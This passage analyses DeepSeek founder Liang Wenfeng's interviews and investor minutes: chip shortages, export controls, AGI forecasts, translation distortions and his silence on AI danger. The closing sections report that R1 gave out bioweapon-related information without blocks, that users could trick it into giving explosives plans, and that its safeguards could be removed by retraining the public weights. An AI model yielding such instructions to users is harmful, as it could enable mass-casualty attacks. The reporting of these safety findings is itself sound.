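Two years later he described the shortage in detail. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. It wanted to buy as many more as it could at a reasonable price, and Liang would have been delighted to spend the whole first round within six months. He thought his purchasing department would be doing outstandingly well if it managed to spend even 20 billion yuan on chips that year. This supports what he told Yu, since DeepSeek had plenty of cash but too few sellers to buy chips from.

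The number is doubtful. In late 2024, ChinaTalk cited chip analyst Dylan Patel's guess that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 H-series chips. Patel may have guessed too high, or Liang may have left out High-Flyer's machines. Someone raising money for chips has little reason to exaggerate how many he already has.

Liang said Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its new Ascend 950 chips, about a tenth of what a large internet company might get. He reckoned that four of them did the work of one Nvidia GB300, and that Huawei was two years behind. He estimated that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s, not counting the research beforehand.

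He added that the internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could buy some "non-compliant" ones. He did not say which rules he meant. The obvious reading is that DeepSeek buys Nvidia chips in breach of American export controls, but an unconfirmed transcript is weak evidence for such a serious charge. If that reading is right, the controls made chips scarcer and more expensive for DeepSeek but did not cut off its supply.

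Liang said DeepSeek was buying Huawei's chips mainly to help make them easier to use. Programmers have long depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips, and have had to rewrite much of their code to use any other company's chips. DeepSeek was working with TileLang, a simpler programming language that works on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, and Liang accepted a 1 or 2% loss in speed. He predicted that within a year everyone would see that software was no longer an obstacle to using Chinese chips. DeepSeek released a set of software components for Huawei's chips on 30 September 2026, but it is too early to judge the prediction. Liang expected Huawei's limited production to remain a problem for about three years.

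### AGI in two, five or ten years

Liang told Yu that AGI might take two, five or ten years, but that it would come within their lifetimes. That forecast cannot be proved wrong before 2034. He told investors that AGI would at least require a model that keeps learning as people do, and no model had met that standard by July 2026, two years after the interview. When the investors asked for a date, he gave none for AGI, but said that Chinese AI agents might match foreign ones within a year or two.

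Liang admitted that people inside DeepSeek disagreed about the route to AGI. The company was betting on mathematics and code, multimodality (working with images and sound as well as text), and language itself. He compared mathematics and code to the board game Go, because a computer can check whether an answer is right and a model can therefore improve by practising on its own. He thought AGI might also require contact with the real world, which is why DeepSeek was working on multimodality.

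DeepSeek's work on mathematics and code produced results first. The company released an early version of its reasoning model R1 in November 2024 and the full model, which it said performed as well as OpenAI's o1, two months later. It had trained R1 largely by rewarding correct answers to problems whose answers a computer could check. Multimodality came much later, in August 2026, when DeepSeek released an experimental version of V4 that can process images. In the minutes, Liang described multimodality as a useful component, like web search, that lay outside the main path to intelligence.

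## How the interviews were translated and read abroad

The interviews reached most foreign readers late. English versions began to spread in November 2024, soon after DeepSeek released an early version of R1. They were already online when the company became famous two months later, so reporters could quote Liang at length without having spoken to him.

### From WeChat to the foreign press

ChinaTalk published a translation of the July 2024 interview by five people on 27 November 2024, and a second DeepSeek translation, *From Hedge Fund to Frontier Model Maker*, on 9 December. Other versions were already circulating by 27 November, when Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2024-11-27* (2024) linked to English texts of both interviews on Google Drive and listed ChinaTalk's as an alternative. Cosmia Nebula's translation of both interviews appeared in late 2024 on LessWrong, a forum known for its discussions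 of AI risk. It is the easiest version to check because the translator included Chinese text and linked to some of the English sources that Waves had quoted.

Demand for the texts surged on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia's shares fell 17%. That day Fortune published Ma's (2025) profile *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*, which took most of its quotations from the second interview. Fortune had asked to interview Liang, but neither High-Flyer nor DeepSeek immediately responded. WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* also drew on published interviews with him and conversations with experts. On 1 March, The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025) reported that Liang had made no public comment and given no interview in the previous month.

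The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN also used the interviews, publishing nine excerpts in Chinese and English in *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek* (Zhao, 2025). The excerpts did not include Liang's complaint about the chip ban. The last two were about why China could not remain a follower.

The China Academy's translation, also dated 27 January, is titled "We're done following", which is more triumphant than anything Liang said. He told Yu that Chinese AI could not follow forever, and that most Chinese companies were still used to following. The China Academy replaced Yu's admiring introduction with an editor's note about an "Eastern-led revolution" that had cost "just $6 million", a sum that covers only V3's final training run. The translation labels the first question "An Yong (Interviewer)", which probably explains MR Online's mistaken byline.

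Even careful readers mixed up the dates. On 28 January, ChinaTalk placed the second interview in November 2024, the month it translated the interview. Sun (2025), a media scholar at the University of Technology Sydney, placed both interviews in 2023 and described Waves as an obscure blog. A reader who thinks Liang spoke in November will take his remarks about V2 as a comment on R1.

### What changed in translation

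Most differences between the English versions affect only the tone, but a few would lead readers to different conclusions about Liang.

In the introduction to the second interview, Yu praises Liang for putting 是非观 before 利害观. The character 观 means an outlook, 利害 means advantage and harm, and 是非 can mean either right and wrong or true and false. ChinaTalk has "right and wrong" before "profits and losses", while Cosmia Nebula's version has "true and false" before "cost and benefit". ChinaTalk's wording makes Liang a man of principle, while Cosmia Nebula's makes him sound more like a scientist. "Right and wrong" is the better choice because 是非观 normally refers to a person's moral sense.

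The difference changes only the meaning of Yu's compliment, because Liang never used the phrase. The compliment is also weak evidence of Liang's ethics, since Yu's example of what Liang puts first is original innovation rather than avoiding harm. The clearest moral judgement in the interview is about Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the food-delivery company Meituan, whose AI start-up had failed. Liang admired him for bearing all the losses so that everyone else could leave unharmed.

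When DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that the company had hired "some of those inscrutable wizards who can deeply understand CUDA", Nvidia's programming software. Waves left out CUDA in its Chinese version and described the staff as 一批高深莫测的奇才, roughly "a group of unfathomable, exceptional talents". ChinaTalk translated this back into English as "unfathomable geniuses" in the introduction, but used Clark's "inscrutable wizards" in Yu's question to Liang.

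The omission of CUDA from Clark's remark matters much more than the choice between "geniuses" and "wizards". Clark had praised skill in programming Nvidia's chips with CUDA, but Yu asked Liang about people of mysterious brilliance. Liang replied that there were no such people, only young researchers. English readers may think he was correcting Clark, but the two statements are compatible because young engineers can be very good at programming Nvidia's chips.

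Waves also made Clark's forecast more dramatic. Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 372* that "Made in China will be a thing for AI models", as it already was for electric cars and drones. Waves wrote in Chinese that these models would become a force nobody can ignore. ChinaTalk translated that faithfully as "a force to be reckoned with", so Clark's casual remark reads almost like a warning in the English translation.

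The third example comes from another Fortune profile, *How DeepSeek's millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek* (Lazarus, 2025), which quotes Liang as saying that for thirty years "[China's tech industry] has only emphasized making money and ignored innovation". In Chinese he said 我们, "we". The bracketed phrase is a reasonable guess at whom he meant, because Yu had asked why Chinese companies rushed to make money. But it makes his confession read like an accusation from someone outside the industry. Liang had spent much of those thirty years in finance, and he went on to say that "we" were held back by old habits.

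Another of Fortune's quotations contains a less noticeable change. Liang said Chinese companies had grown used to making money from other people's inventions, 但这并非是一种理所当然, meaning that nobody should take the arrangement for granted. ChinaTalk has "this isn't inevitable", and Sun's article has "that doesn't have to be the case". The China Academy wrote "this isn't sustainable", which Ma repeated. Liang was rejecting the idea that China's natural role is to apply what others invent, but in Fortune he seems to predict that the business model will fail.

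The China Academy also removed some of Liang's hedging. When Yu suggested that the world's fifty best AI researchers might not work for Chinese companies, Liang replied that "perhaps" DeepSeek could develop such people itself. In the China Academy's version, he says "we aim to cultivate our own". Sun wrote that Liang was confident his team included many of China's top fifty, which Liang never said. The China Academy also has Liang call natural language "fundamental to human-like intelligence" when he discusses the route to AGI. This resembles his 2023 conjecture, but the words are not in the Chinese text of 2024.

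Cosmia Nebula's translation is usually close to the original but garbles Liang's estimate of the fourfold gap. It compares an unspecified party with "the best domestic or foreign level", so a reader could miss his admission that the whole country was behind.

Headlines distorted the interviews most. Liang said Chinese AI needed a community of companies and researchers like the one around Nvidia. The full headline of Benzinga's *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng Says China Put Profits Over Innovation* includes the claim that "Beijing must build" such an ecosystem, which assigns the job to the government. In South Korea, The Asia Business Daily's *"Stop Fare Evasion Now," Criticized by China* reported his wish that China stop free-riding on foreign technology. The Korean expression for free-riding also means travelling without a ticket, which probably explains the headline. The article itself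 has the correct phrase.

### Idealist, patriot or businessman

Many early readers saw Liang as a research idealist. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk described him as acting "out of the goodness of his heart", out of curiosity and with a very long-term view of how the work would pay off. He compared DeepSeek with early OpenAI, recalling that its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in 2019 that he had no idea how it would make money. Lazarus put the heading "Curiosity rather than cash" over a passage that combined the piano comparison with colleagues' reports that Liang did not care about wealth or fame.

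Liang's later conduct gives this reading some support. He kept DeepSeek focused on research after its chatbot became popular, and he put a large sum of his own money into the first funding round. For that reason, ChinaTalk still found his conviction hard to doubt in August 2026. But Schneider's comparison with OpenAI is also a reason for caution, since OpenAI later closed its models and became very commercial. Yu had raised this precedent with Liang. Liang also does not treat idealism and profit as opposites. ChinaTalk reports that he told investors a worthy mission strengthens a company's route to commercial success.

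The China Academy and CGTN presented Liang as a voice of national ambition. They could quote much of the second interview to support this, including his statement that China needs someone at the technical frontier. The first interview offers much less, because in it he discusses China mainly as a place to hire people, and his hopes for the technology are about access, not national standing. The change is partly due to Yu, who in 2024 repeatedly asked how DeepSeek differed from other Chinese companies and why it surprised Americans. Liang also spoke generously of Western engineers, whose work he wanted China to join.

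His public position has since moved closer to the official one. On 20 January 2025 he spoke at a meeting where Premier Li Qiang collected opinions on the government's annual work report. By the time of the 2026 investor minutes, ChinaTalk thought he had "somewhat settled into the national-champion role", and it picked out the phrase "historic mission" from his remarks on escaping dependence on foreign hardware. It also thought he was reluctant to be openly part of "China, Inc.", and noted his comment that the government would not give DeepSeek a cent if it failed. ChinaTalk warned against taking that literally, because he was trying to assure investors he would look after their money.

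Sun argued that nobody listening to Liang would think he wanted to be the "poster child" of China's nation-building project or was after a quick profit. She thought he was a different kind of businessman, and that his real targets were the leaders of China's own technology industry, who would have to change their methods or make way for younger people. She called his preference for curious graduates over people with seniority and credentials revolutionary in China.

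This reading fits the second interview best, because it explains why Liang talks so much about China and so little about defeating America. It also fits his answer about Zhu Xiaohu, a venture capitalist who wants AI start-ups to find paying customers quickly. Liang said Zhu's approach was consistent but better suited to companies that want fast money. He added that America's most profitable companies had spent years building up their technology, so he was arguing for a more patient way to make money. Sun's evidence is sometimes shaky, though. She wrote that none of Liang's team had studied abroad, but he had said only that nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas. She also wondered how long he could afford his idealism, which seems a reasonable question given that he later needed outside money.

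### The chip remark as evidence on export controls

Liang's comment that chips were a bigger problem than money is useful to supporters of American export controls. He had named the controls as his main difficulty, which counters the impression many people got from DeepSeek's R1 model that the controls had failed.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for stronger export controls a few weeks before the excitement over R1. He defended them again in an essay that LessWrong readers discussed under the title *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*. He argued that R1 did not weaken the case for them, because future models would need far more chips and the controls could still decide whether Chinese companies got them. Amodei had also noticed the interviews, and wrote that DeepSeek's people came across as smart, curious researchers who wanted to make useful technology,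 but he thought policy should depend on the authoritarian government above them. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so he also had a commercial interest in the outcome.

Marina Zhang, who studies Chinese innovation at the University of Technology Sydney, told WIRED that DeepSeek had used software to get more out of its hardware, and that working openly with others had eased its lack of resources and sped up development. If so, the export controls may have pushed a capable rival to become more efficient. According to Lazarus, Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, alleged instead that DeepSeek was using advanced Nvidia chips in violation of the rules, which would mean that some chips were getting past the controls.

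The interview can't settle this dispute, because each side can quote it. Liang told Yu that the ban was a problem, and also that DeepSeek was looking for new designs to do more with limited resources. His remark about the ban is good evidence that the controls hurt DeepSeek, but it doesn't show whether they slowed Chinese AI as a whole. If the comment about "non-compliant" chips in the 2026 minutes means what it appears to mean, both Liang and Wang may have been right, since a company can obtain restricted chips and still have far too few.

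### The silence on AI danger

No one in either interview asks or says anything about whether advanced AI could be dangerous. Liang expects a machine to match human intelligence within his lifetime, but he and Yu never discuss how people might misuse it or lose control of it.

The closest he came in 2023 was to say that he wanted even small applications to have cheap access to large models, so that a few people and companies would not monopolise the technology. This is a real concern about power, but he raised it in answer to a question about DeepSeek's business model. His solution was also to share more, whereas many people who worry about dangerous AI want developers to be more careful about what they release.

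In 2024 Liang recalled that parents in Guangdong in the 1990s had thought education was useless because money was easy to make. Now, he said, even the chance to drive a taxi might have gone. ChinaTalk translated this as "might be gone soon", which sounds like a forecast about self-driving cars. The Chinese has no "soon" and doesn't mention AI, so he may have been thinking of a crowded job market. Either way, he told the story to explain why Chinese people would come to value difficult research, not to warn them about unemployment.

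As early as November 2024, ChinaTalk pointed out in its introduction to the translation that DeepSeek's mission statement, unlike earlier ones from companies pursuing AGI, left out safety, competition and the stakes for humanity. The statement mentioned only unravelling the mystery of AGI with curiosity.

It would be unfair to conclude from the interviews alone that Liang doesn't care about the dangers of AI. Yu writes about venture capital and never asked him about them, and founders rarely raise awkward subjects unprompted. Still, Liang had chances to bring them up. When Yu asked how the development of large models would end, he described specialised companies supplying one another. He also said that when he thought about competition, he asked whether something would make society more efficient, without mentioning the harm it might do.

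The 2026 minutes are stronger evidence, because Liang opened that meeting with a long talk on subjects he chose himself. ChinaTalk found that the dangers of AGI never came up in four hours, and suggested that he may be less worried about the consequences of a race to build it. His audience didn't press him on the dangers either. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, one questioner asks how long it will take to overcome China's shortage of computing power so that it doesn't hold AGI back. People raising money have little reason to dwell on the risks of their product, so we still don't know what Liang thinks in private. But danger evidently isn't an important part of how he explains DeepSeek to a journalist or to investors.

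Other people at DeepSeek have said more, partly after criticism from abroad. In early 2025 Amodei urged the company to take concerns about AI autonomy seriously. Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek* quotes him on a test of whether models would give out information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did worse than almost any other model Anthropic had tested and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever".

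DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of R1 with the version of the R1 paper that appeared in Nature in September 2025. It rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better when a separate system screened the conversations. The researchers acknowledged that users could trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions, such as plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning ability could make such plans more workable. They also said that anyone with the public weights could retrain the model and weaken its protections. Liang had told Yu that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, which may be true of the company, but his researchers were now describing possible harm to others.

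Two months later Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that he was positive about the technology but negative about its likely effect on society. He expected AI to threaten jobs within five to ten years and to take over much of the remaining work within ten to twenty, and he wanted technology companies to defend the public. His warning was much more direct than Liang's aside about taxis, though it concerned employment rather than the loss of control that Amodei had raised.

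The December 2026 risk policy has more practical force than either statement because it allows DeepSeek to restrict the release of a model's weights. In the 2024 interview, Liang discussed closed models only as a business strategy.
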